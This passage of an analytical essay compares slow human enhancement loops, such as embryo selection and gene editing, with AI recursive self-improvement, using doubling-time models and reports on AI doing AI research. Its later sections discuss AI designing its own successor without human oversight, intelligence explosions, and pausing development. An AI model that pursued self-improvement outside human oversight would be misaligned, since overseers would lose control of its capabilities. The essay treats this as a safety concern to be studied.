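Attempts to make human sperm from stem cells have not been much more successful. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* reports that researchers at the University of Pennsylvania combined human stem cells with cells from mouse testes and transplanted them into live mice. Some of the human cells began meiosis, but none became mature sperm. In *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*, Delange (2026) considers it too early to sell laboratory-made sperm as a treatment.

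Iterated selection would be harder still, because it needs both eggs and sperm and has to work several times in a row. If a line of embryos had a 50% chance of getting through each round, only one line in 64 would survive six rounds. Cells also pick up mutations while they grow in the laboratory, and six rounds would give them more time to do so.

Forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of 2033 for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells, according to the encyclopedia entry. If six rounds of selection could start that year, which is very optimistic, the first researchers born from them would begin work in about 2069.

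### Editing an embryo

Gene editing could make many changes in one step instead of over several rounds. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. He went to prison, and many scientists called for a moratorium on such editing.

Visscher and colleagues modelled the effects of editing many variants at once, if that became safe. They chose the variants with the strongest known links to several diseases and assumed that these variants cause the disease. In their model, ten edits cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6% and of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%. The risk of depression fell only from 15% to 9%. Five edits lowered LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, by about five standard deviations.

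Visscher and colleagues think editing could one day change intelligence too, but they did not model it. Their figures for cholesterol are a poor guide because cholesterol depends partly on rare variants with very large effects. Most variants linked to complex traits change them by less than about 1% of a standard deviation per copy, or 0.15 IQ points. If each edit added one copy of such a variant, ten edits would add at most about 1.5 points, and adding 15 points would take at least 100 edits.

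Making that many edits would be dangerous with current tools, which sometimes change the wrong piece of DNA. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing such a mistake, 63% of embryos given 100 edits would have at least one. Scientists would also need to know which variants affect the brain. A polygenic score can use a variant that merely sits beside one that does, but adding that variant to an embryo would not help the child and might do harm.

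Visscher and colleagues estimate that editing tens or hundreds of the variants behind common diseases might become technically possible in about 30 years. If so, a person edited as an embryo in 2055 would finish a doctorate in about 2086.

Companies are starting with single genes that cause disease. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company testing its technology on cells in the laboratory. The company could not easily move to a clinical trial in the United States, because Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from overseeing trials that genetically modify embryos. Amato expects the same prohibition to prevent US trials of eggs made from skin cells.

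People in most countries strongly oppose editing embryos for intelligence, but some countries may be more willing to allow it. Visscher and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of respondents in India supported it, and they suggest that governments might allow it for fear of falling behind.

### Editing an adult

Gene editing in adults, which Pearce hopes for, is the only genetic method that would avoid waiting for a child to grow up. Unlike an embryo, an adult could also decide whether the risk was worth taking.

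Editing an adult brain would be harder than editing an embryo, because an embryo starts as one cell and an adult brain has about 86 billion neurons. In the first approved treatment based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for sickle cell disease, doctors take blood-forming cells out of the patient, edit them and put them back. Nobody can do that with a brain, so the editing tools would have to travel to the neurons, perhaps inside a harmless virus, and get past the barrier that keeps most large molecules in the blood out of the brain. Some neurons would receive all the edits, others a few and many none.

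The treatment would also be hard to repeat. After one dose, the immune system usually makes antibodies against the virus, so a second dose of the same virus may not work. A geneticist who invented a better set of edits might therefore be unable to use them on herself unless she could deliver them another way.

Even perfect delivery might not do much, because many of the relevant genes have their effect before adulthood. Others still affect how neurons communicate and learn, so editing might still help an adult, but nobody knows how much. If 100 edits would add 15 points in an embryo, but only half of those variants still mattered in an adult and the virus reached only half the neurons, the gain might be about 4 points.

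Visscher and colleagues point out that current gene editing in patients targets single genes with large effects. They don't know whether this kind of editing will ever work for traits that depend on many genes, particularly in hard-to-reach tissue such as the brain.

### Waiting for the first children to grow up

A new drug for adults can fail within hours or months, but some of the harm from a change made before birth might not appear for decades. Doctors can check for birth defects at birth, and intelligence tests are fairly informative by about age ten. But schizophrenia and bipolar disorder usually begin in the late teens or twenties, and fertility problems may go unnoticed until a person tries to have children. Finding out whether those children are healthy takes even longer.

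Hayashi's mice lived only two or three years, so scientists soon knew that their lifespans were normal. A similar test in humans would take about 80 years. Scientists also cannot learn from animals whether a genetic change makes a person a better researcher or more likely to develop schizophrenia.

Mitochondrial donation shows how long it can take to gather evidence on a new reproductive treatment. It prevents certain inherited diseases caused by faulty DNA in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Doctors move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg, before or after fertilisation, into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria and has had its own nuclear DNA removed. *Emerging therapeutic strategies for mitochondrial DNA-related diseases* reports that monkeys born after one form of the treatment have shown no detectable harm in long-term follow-up. Britain approved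 the treatment in 2015, but doctors in Newcastle did not publish results for their first eight children until 2025, when all were still babies or toddlers. Mitochondrial donation leaves the nuclear DNA unchanged, so regulators would probably demand at least as much evidence for embryos after six rounds of selection or 100 edits.

*Methods for strong human germline engineering* is more optimistic and suggests that developers could begin with a few edits or one or two rounds of selection and then gradually do more. This would limit the harm from an early mistake. But if they went from one round to two, then four, then six, and before each increase waited until the children were ten, the waiting alone would take 30 years.

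Developers might not wait for the first enhanced children to grow up before producing more. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in 1978, and doctors were treating large numbers of couples long before she was old enough to have a child. That turned out well, but IVF leaves an embryo's DNA to chance, whereas strong selection or editing would shift many children's genomes in the same direction. If 10,000 such children were born each year and a serious problem appeared at age 25, a quarter of a million people could already have the same altered genes.

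## Whether small gains per generation compound

A loop that takes thirty years per cycle could still transform human ability if each generation's gain made the next one larger. The result depends on how the gains combine with the waiting times, which Toby Ord modelled for Forethought in 2026.

### Ability and time, turn by turn

Most models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous. A common equation is dA/dt = kA^r, where A is ability, t is time, and k and r are constants. If r is 1, ability grows exponentially. If r is even slightly above 1, ability reaches infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to literally become infinite, but growth could follow such a curve for a while before something stopped it.

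Real feedback loops move in steps, because an improved mind has to exist before it can improve anything. Ord therefore writes Aₙ for ability after n turns of the loop, and f(Aₙ) for the gain which that ability makes possible:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If ability starts at 100 and rises 10% each generation, it reaches 110, then 121, then about 133. If the nth generation takes time Tₙ, the first n generations take T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ.

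No finite number of turns can make ability infinite, since each one adds a finite amount to a finite total. Ability can reach infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many turns fit in before it, which is possible if the turns get shorter fast enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985, in which computers do the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and so on, the infinite series takes four years in total.

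Under Ord's theorem, a singularity occurs exactly when the turn times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the turn times have no finite total, only finitely many turns happen before any given date, and they can't take ability to infinity. If the gains have a finite total, ability never rises by more than that total, however many turns there are. If both conditions hold, infinitely many turns happen before some date, and together they raise ability past every finite level.

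Doing very well on one condition does not make up for failing the other. Turn times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to stay finite, so there is no singularity even if the gains are enormous.

### A loop with a thirty-year floor

Human self-enhancement fails the time condition. If each turn of the loop takes at least thirty years, only three fit into a century. If each generation made the next turn 10% shorter, the turns would take 30 years, 27, 24.3 and so on, and infinitely many would fit into 300 years. But by the thirtieth turn, an embryo would have to become a productive scientist in about 17 months. If childhood and training take at least twenty years, the shortening would stop after four turns.

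Selected children could be born in any year, so ability would rise smoothly rather than in thirty-year jumps. Ord also considers a continuous model, in which progress at any time depends on ability a fixed time earlier, and a singularity is impossible there too.

The theorem rules out a singularity, but growth without one can still be very fast. If each human generation were a hundred times as good at research as the last, ability would double every four and a half years, even with thirty years between generations. The minimum generation time makes the human loop slow only if the gain per generation is also fairly small.

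Ord gives a formula that combines the two:

doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(ability after the turn ÷ ability before it)

With thirty-year generations, it gives these results:

| Gain in research output per turn | Doubling time | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,090 years | 0.03% |
| 10% | 218 years | 0.32% |
| 50% | 51 years | 1.4% |
| 100% | 30 years | 2.3% |

Growth would be slow even with shorter generations. If each generation raised research output by 10%, cutting the generation time from 30 years to 20 would reduce the doubling time from 218 years to 145. Keeping 30-year generations but raising the gain to 20% would reduce it to 114 years. For research output to grow at 3% a year, like a healthy economy, it would have to increase about 2.4-fold in each 30-year generation.

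### What a gain in IQ does to research

Selecting the best of ten embryos offers a gain of about 7.3 IQ points. Using Ord's formula requires knowing how those points would affect research output, and two kinds of study suggest quite different answers.

The Finnish study of inventors that Marginal Revolution quoted is more encouraging. Aghion and colleagues linked the IQ scores of about 350,000 men, who took the test during military service, to applications at the European Patent Office. The sample included 4,754 inventors. Men at the very top of the IQ range were five to six times as likely to invent as men in the middle, and 19% of inventors came from the top 5%. The effect of IQ held up in a comparison of brothers close in age, which matters here because embryo selection is also a choice between siblings.

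Suppose each extra IQ point raises a person's chance of inventing by the same percentage. The increase would have to be about 5% per point for 19% of inventors to come from the top 5%. A gain of 7.3 points would then make people about 45% more likely to invent, which is close to the 50% row of the table.

Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, review evidence that points to a smaller effect. They describe a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.19 between cognitive ability and creative achievement in science. A gain of 7.3 IQ points is about half a standard deviation, so this correlation predicts a gain of only 0.09 standard deviations in achievement. The increase in research output depends on how widely scientists' output varies. If a scientist one standard deviation above average produces two or three times as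 much as an average one, output rises by 7% to 11%.

Neither figure directly measures the gain per turn. The 45% is about how many people apply for a patent, and most patents have nothing to do with improving minds. The correlation comes mainly from a questionnaire about self-reported achievements, and the meta-analysis left out studies of gifted people. Together, the two figures make 10% and 50% reasonable low and high cases, with doubling times of about 200 and 50 years.

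Wai and Brown find little support for the idea that extra ability stops mattering above some threshold. If it did, further gains would be wasted on people who were already very able. The studies that did find a threshold tended to be small and placed it at different levels. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reaches the same conclusion from 50 years of research on gifted young people, and notes that more than a third of the range of ability lies within the top 1%.

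But even people with exceptional ability often don't become researchers. In *When lightning strikes twice* (2016), Makel and colleagues followed 259 people who had scored the equivalent of an IQ of 160 or more as young adolescents. By the age of 40, 37% had doctorates, 7.5% had university tenure and 9% held patents. These rates are extraordinary, but each applied to only a minority of the group. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), a blog post by a participant in a similar study, quotes results from Lubinski, Benbow and Kell. Four decades after that study began, its participants had published 7,572 refereed articles and secured 681 patents, but only 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. Others had become executives or lawyers. Human enhancement is a tiny field, so most enhanced people would probably work on something else.

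### The effect at the extreme

A small shift in the average has a much larger effect on how many people are exceptionally able. If everyone in a group gains 7.3 points and the spread stays the same, the numbers change like this:

| IQ above | Per 100,000 before | Per 100,000 after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 15,900 | 30,400 | 1.9 times |
| 130 | 2,280 | 6,510 | 2.9 times |
| 145 | 135 | 598 | 4.4 times |
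| 160 | 3 | 22 | 7 times |

This happens because a bell curve falls more and more steeply towards its end. Many more people score just below 145 than above it, so a shift of 7.3 points moves a good number of them past 145.

Choosing the best embryo would raise the average but also slightly reduce the variation between children. On the assumptions behind the 7.3-point gain, the standard deviation would fall from 15 to about 14.5, and people above 145 would be 3.5 times as common, instead of the 4.4 times expected with an unchanged spread. Failed transfers would reduce the effect further.

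The increase also applies only to the children whose parents used selection. If they were 2.5% of American babies, roughly the share now born through IVF, the number of people above 145 in the generation would rise by at most about 9%, or around 400 people a year. That could still be valuable if discoveries depend mainly on a few outstanding scientists. But the Finnish figures already include the most able men, so adding this effect to the 45% would count it twice.

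### Adding up over generations

A woman born from a selected embryo will pass on about half of her genetic advantage. Suppose selection gave her 7.3 points, and she has a child with a man whose parents did not use selection, choosing the best of ten embryos herself. The child starts with 3.65 points from her and gains another 7.3, for a total of about 11. If later generations do the same, the total rises to 12.8, then 13.7, but never passes 14.6. The loop would therefore stall even if each generation took only a week.

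If both parents come from selected families in every generation, the gains accumulate fully, and five generations add about 36 points, or slightly less as selection uses up variation. Measured in IQ points, this growth is linear. But if every 7.3 points makes people 45% more likely to invent, inventors would become about 6.4 times as common over the same five generations, which is exponential growth. As with chess ratings, whether the gains seem to add or multiply depends on the choice of scale, but Ord shows that this choice usually doesn't affect whether a singularity occurs.

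Small gains per generation can accumulate without a self-improvement loop, as they did in dairy cow breeding. The loop adds something only if the improved people make the next gain bigger or quicker. Embryo selection would leave them little room to make it bigger. Even a perfect genetic score would raise the gain from selecting among ten embryos to only about 10 points.

Other methods also have limits. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that cloning an exceptionally able donor could produce a child three or four standard deviations above average in one step. But a clone can't be expected to exceed the donor, and cloning the clone would add nothing because the genome would be the same. Choosing eggs and sperm before fertilisation might add about two standard deviations, if someone could read their DNA without destroying them. For gains to continue over many generations, improved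 researchers would have to keep inventing methods, each with a higher limit than the last.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Meanwhile, the problems may be getting harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat economic growth as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The growth rate of American productivity has not risen since the 1930s, although the country's research effort has grown 23-fold. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity, the growth produced per researcher, has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5.3% a year, a rate that halves it every 13 years.

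Research productivity that halves every 13 years falls by four-fifths over a thirty-year generation. If couples used embryo selection and their children became 50% more productive as researchers, the gain would offset less than eight years of that decline. A 10% gain would offset less than two. To offset the whole decline, each generation would need to be about five times as productive at research as its parents.

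Research productivity declines much more slowly in some fields than in others. It halves about every 20 years for new drugs and every 10 years for computer chips. For cancer, it halves every 12 years if one measures research by clinical trials and every 116 years if one counts all publications. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and then declined, so ideas in a young field may get easier to find before they get harder. Human enhancement could be at that early stage.

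A loop depends most on how quickly progress makes further progress harder. Bloom and colleagues measure this with a number β: each time a technology doubles, the next gain of the same percentage becomes 2^β times as hard. A 2017 version of their paper puts β at 3.4 for the whole economy and only 0.2 for computer chips, but gives no estimate for enhancement. If the science of enhancement resembles computer chips, each doubling would make the next gain about 15% harder, and slightly better researchers could make up for that. If it resembles the whole economy, each doubling would make the next gain more than ten times as hard, and the loop would soon become very slow.

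Some economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked the patents of American firms for 45 years and found that firms now get more patents from the same research input. Patents are still about as strongly associated with growth in a firm's productivity as they used to be, but the growth that patents do not explain has fallen. If they are right, the fall of four-fifths is a poor guide to how hard the next generation of researchers would find their work. However, patents vary in how much progress they represent, and firms may have learned to file more of them for smaller advances.

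*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, also finds that research in manufacturing has become more effective since 1976. It attributes the disappointing growth to new ideas making rivals' technologies obsolete sooner, so that each gain lasts for less time. This would be a different obstacle to compounding, because a loop needs gains that add to earlier ones rather than just replace them.

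Research has continued even on the pessimistic figures. Societies have made up for falling productivity mostly by employing more researchers, and American research effort has grown by about 4.3% a year. At that rate, research effort grows by 50% in nine to ten years, whereas a generation of enhanced children would take thirty.

### Whether the loop has closed

The loop closes when people improved by a method help to improve that method. One test is whether progress would have been slower without them.

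The estimated IQ gain from embryo selection has grown. In 2016, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that using the best genetic score of the time to choose among ten embryos could add about 3 IQ points. The estimate fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points for typical patients after accounting for the eggs and embryos that fail at each stage of IVF. A later forum post, *How to have Polygenically Screened Children*, put the gain from screening at 3 to 8 points. By 2026, estimates for ten embryos had reached about 6 or 7 points, before counting failed transfers.

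The estimated gain therefore roughly doubled in ten years, faster than in any row of the doubling-time table. But the first baby whose parents had used polygenic selection was born in mid-2020 and is now six, so everyone who improved the method had an unselected genome. They improved it with DNA and test results from more people, and with better statistical methods for finding the variants that matter. This is the kind of progress that Chollet and Engelbart described.

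The gain is unlikely to keep doubling every decade. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the ceiling for ten embryos at about 9 points, so most of the possible improvement has already happened. Ord warns more generally that returns measured over a limited period can't show whether a process will explode, because that depends on how the returns change later.

The answer is less clear for education. The geneticists who built the new scores needed years of training, and some of what they learned came from earlier geneticists with similar training. On Engelbart's view, this feedback loop has been running for a long time. But it is hard to attribute the progress since 2016 to better training, because training probably changed much less in ten years than the size of the genetic databases did.

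For embryo selection, the loop can't close before the mid-2040s, when the child born in 2020 could start a doctorate at the usual age. That child's parents chose by health scores, though, and children whose parents choose by IQ scores today won't reach that stage until the early 2050s. Even if everything went well, the effect would be small at first. If 2.5% of a generation came from selected embryos, and as a group they produced 50% more research than they otherwise would have, total research output would rise by 1.25%. At that gain per generation, output would take nearly 1,700 years to double. A society that expanded its research workforce by 4.3% a year would get the same 1.25% increase in less than four months.

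## What a slow human loop implies about AI

People have improved their tools, schools and methods for thousands of years without causing an intelligence explosion, and some sceptics conclude that AI won't cause one either. Vinding supports this view with an argument that Ramez Naam made in 2010. Naam held that teams of people and computers are already more intelligent than any single person, and that they improve themselves, as Intel does with its own chips. Yet Intel and Google had been growing more slowly as they got bigger. Vinding adds that even if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on software, they would soon run short of something else, such as hardware or energy.

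Human history is good evidence about AI only if the two loops have the same weaknesses. Human self-enhancement may have failed to explode because the loop is absent, slow or weak, and each explanation implies something different about AI.

### Three readings of the same history

Yudkowsky argues that nobody has ever used the results of research to improve the brain that does the research. If he is right, history contains no example of a closed loop and can't show how fast one would run. An AI loop could be closed, because a model that finds a better way to train models changes the circuitry of its successor, and the successor doesn't have to relearn the basics. But the lack of a human example isn't evidence for an intelligence explosion, and some of the sceptic's evidence still applies, because hardware shortages slow research whoever is doing it.

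If the human loop is only slow, people may not have been running it long enough for the gains to show. Ten turns of thirty years take three centuries, while ten turns of six months take five years. The sceptic can reply that tools can be improved in much less time than it takes to raise a generation of children, and that Intel's loop didn't lead to runaway improvement either. But human engineers took part in every turn of Intel's loop, and they thought no faster at the end than at the beginning. Intel would be a closer comparison to AI if its engineers had doubled in speed along with the chips.

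The sceptic's inference is strongest if the loop is weak because extra intelligence adds little to research output. If each turn of the loop raises output by 1%, output takes about 70 turns to double, which is 35 years even if each turn takes only six months.

However, a human loop can be weak for reasons that don't apply to AI. Embryo selection, for example, can only pick from the few embryos a couple has, and programmers face no such limit. A poor return on intelligence itself would apply to AI too, but the human evidence on that is mixed. Estimates of the extra research output from a gain of 7.3 IQ points ranged from about 10% to 50%, which is a decent return on half a standard deviation. The steep fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured is more discouraging.

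AI researchers have tried to estimate the return directly. Forethought cites an estimate that each doubling of research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software 1.2 times, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, twice the effort makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient. The same computers can then run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, so the next round is bigger and progress speeds up. At 0.4, twice the effort brings only a 32% improvement, the next round is smaller, and the process fizzles out. The best guess is just above 1, the dividing line between these outcomes, but the range extends well below it, so a weak AI loop remains possible.

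### Generation times compared

Ord, writing for Forethought, points out that AI has many feedback loops of very different lengths. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. A better method of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, takes months to improve a model. Improving the software around a model, such as its instructions and tools, can take seconds.

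The table applies Ord's doubling-time formula to loops that all gain 50% per turn. Where the sources give only a rough range, such as "decades" or "years", the generation time is an assumption.

| Loop | Generation time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| From embryo to researcher | 30 years | 51 years |
| New kind of chip-making machine | 20 years | 34 years |
| New chip factories | 3 years | 5 years |
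| New AI model, including the research | 6 months | 10 months |
| Training run alone | 3 months | 5 months |

The six-month AI loop doubles ability 60 times as fast as the human loop, entirely because its generations are shorter. The AI does not have to be any better than people at turning ability into further ability. But AI progress that depended on new chip-making machines would be nearly as slow as embryo selection.

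A short loop doesn't by itself make improvement fast. If each turn of a ten-second loop improved a model's ability by 50%, its ability would double every 17 seconds, which doesn't happen. An AI that keeps rewriting its own instructions may find some improvements, but Ord expects them to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. The improvements to Yudkowsky's compiler ran out in the same way.

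Ord also thinks it very unlikely that anyone can shorten the important loops towards zero. A minimum loop time would prevent a singularity, but progress could still be fast. In Ray Solomonoff's example, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and each later one takes three. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and a year later they are 512 times as fast.

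Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion could go through several phases. AI progress would begin at the pace of human research, accelerate as machines took over and the generation time fell, continue for a while at a steady machine pace, and then level off. The human loop has little room to accelerate this way, because childhood and training can't get much shorter.

### What could hold AI back

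An AI generation also has slow steps. Training a new model is the main delay in the software loop, though Forethought notes that fine-tuning a finished one takes much less time. AI might shorten the training, but an AI researcher with a promising idea still has to test it, often by training another model. If a company's researchers suddenly worked ten times as fast, they would have ten times as many ideas to test on the same number of chips.

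Data could be another limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a disagreement over how much real-world experience a self-improving AI would need. Tom Davidson of Forethought is optimistic that AI can learn mostly in digital environments, because human learning shows that far more efficient methods exist. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about 20 hours. Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, replies that much of the data for AI research doesn't exist yet, since it consists of skills that experts have never written down and studies that nobody has run. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, he expects that AI would need months of recordings and that the first attempt to use them would fail.

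AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken decades, because developers can't safely crash a million cars to learn from the results. AI research includes both kinds of problem. A program can check a proof or a piece of code almost at once, but nobody can quickly judge whether a research programme was worth ten years of work.

There seems to be much more room for improvement in AI than in embryo selection. Forethought estimates that AI software could become about a trillion times as efficient before reaching physical limits, and that better chips could add another factor of a million. These figures are extremely uncertain. But even a perfect polygenic score would add only about 10 IQ points to the best of ten embryos, so the AI estimate could be a billion times too high and still leave more to gain. Ord cautions that an intelligence explosion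 might stall long before it reached those limits, for example because neural networks are not the best possible design.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible future AI system that designs its own successor without human help. The company thinks AI has not reached that point and may never do so, but AI already does a large share of the development work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a way to track that share. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, Anthropic's Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and about 30,000 AI agents were running at a time. Claude did none of the measured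 work fully autonomously, so Anthropic's loop, like Intel's, still includes people.

If AI does a quarter of the work, the work doesn't necessarily go a quarter faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, looked for an effect on the pace of progress. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

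The doubling is a rough figure that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on how much of the acceleration came from AI, which is the question that matters most here.

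If the figure is about right, AI must be making researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. A model's capabilities depend on both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
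2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments is fixed, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed today is higher still. Cotra guesses about ten times.

Anthropic staff informally estimated a gain of about 12 times. A tenfold gain in labour seems to have become a twofold gain in progress, so Vinding was right that other bottlenecks appear when the intelligent part of the system improves. But doubling the pace is still a big change, especially in a loop that takes months.

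This is better evidence about speed than about intelligence. Cotra compares the effect to giving every researcher ten days of work per day, which is different from improving their ideas. Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to measuring judgment. It compared how well Claude and human researchers chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing better experiments is valuable when chips are scarce because it gets more out of each chip.

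### How to tell the readings apart

An AI company could distinguish between the three readings more directly than historians can, because it can change one thing at a time. It could give one team its newest model and another team last year's, give both the same number of chips, and ask each to improve the next model. If the team with the old model did just as well, the gains would not be feeding back into further improvement, and the apparent loop would be ordinary progress.

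To find out how much depends on speed, the company could run the same model faster or slower. If running it five times as fast makes research almost five times as fast, thinking time is the main constraint. If it makes little difference, the researchers are mostly waiting for experiments. To test for a weak loop, the company could give several generations of models the same working time and the same experiments. If much more capable models make only slightly better use of them, the sceptic's lesson from human history applies to AI too.

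Geneticists could also run a human version of the last test by checking, in pairs of adult siblings who are both scientists, whether the one with the higher polygenic score does better research. They would need a very large sample, since few families contain two researchers, but they wouldn't have to wait for selected children to grow up.

Even good experiments might not show what happens later, because returns can change. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. CSET also notes that nearly all the relevant data come from companies' patchy, voluntary releases. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times. That would show whether a loop was getting shorter, which is hard to infer from benchmark scores.

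### Could AI speed up the human loop?

Someone who wants enhanced humans might have AI do the biological research. An AI could look for the DNA variants that cause differences in ability, or work out how to reset the chemical marks in laboratory-made eggs and sperm. It might solve these problems much sooner than people would.

It couldn't do the same for childhood. Suppose iterated embryo selection needs 15 more years of research, and six rounds of selection plus the child's growing up and training then take 36 years. If AI made the research ten times as fast, the total would fall from 51 years to 37.5, and even instant research would leave 36. Transformer gives a similar example from medicine, where an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which drugs slow ageing. People on both sides of the argument about data mostly accept that such delays would remain.

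AI could still increase the gain from each turn of the loop, even without shortening it. In one ten-year study, it might help doctors compare a hundred drugs instead of one and pick the best for the next study. Drugs, implants and gene editing for adults would benefit most from faster research because researchers don't have to wait for the users to grow up, though each would still need human trials.

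If AI designed every improvement, people might become far more intelligent without a human self-improvement loop. The loop would close only if the enhanced people contributed something to the next step that the AI could not have done as well without them. That may be difficult by the time today's embryos are old enough to try.

### Whether AI should wait

A child from an embryo chosen this month would finish a doctorate in about 2058. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers will arrive in 2027. If they are even roughly right, enhanced children will grow up too late to influence how people build such AI, unless development pauses for a very long time.

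There are good reasons for some delay, whatever one thinks of enhancement. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align AI of this kind, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Ord worries that self-improving AI would gain dangerous capabilities faster than people could make it safe, and that bigger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from moderately dangerous ones. The human loop is inherently slow. A six-month AI loop would complete 50 turns in the 25 years that a problem with enhanced children might take to appear.

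The AI companies have begun to discuss slowing down too. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Each company would set limits based partly on how well its models predict text, and would not cross a limit until it had got better at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Anthropic has also said it wants the option to "slow or temporarily pause" development so that society and alignment research can keep up (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its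 code*).

These proposals would give today's researchers more time. Waiting for better researchers, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen would like, could take thirty years or more. In that time chips would probably get cheaper, so more groups would be able to break the agreement, and a single defector could undo the work of everyone who had kept to it. A long pause would also deny people the medicines and other benefits that AI might have brought, and many of them would die before it ended. Some of the enhanced children might also grow up to work on AI capabilities instead of safety.

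A pause also wouldn't let people catch up with AI for long. Suppose one generation of enhancement, about thirty years, made researchers 50% more productive. Once the pause ended, an AI loop that gained 50% every six months would match that improvement in its first six months. So the case for waiting has to be that a more capable generation could solve the alignment problem before anyone restarted the loop, and that today's researchers couldn't solve it given the same thirty years.
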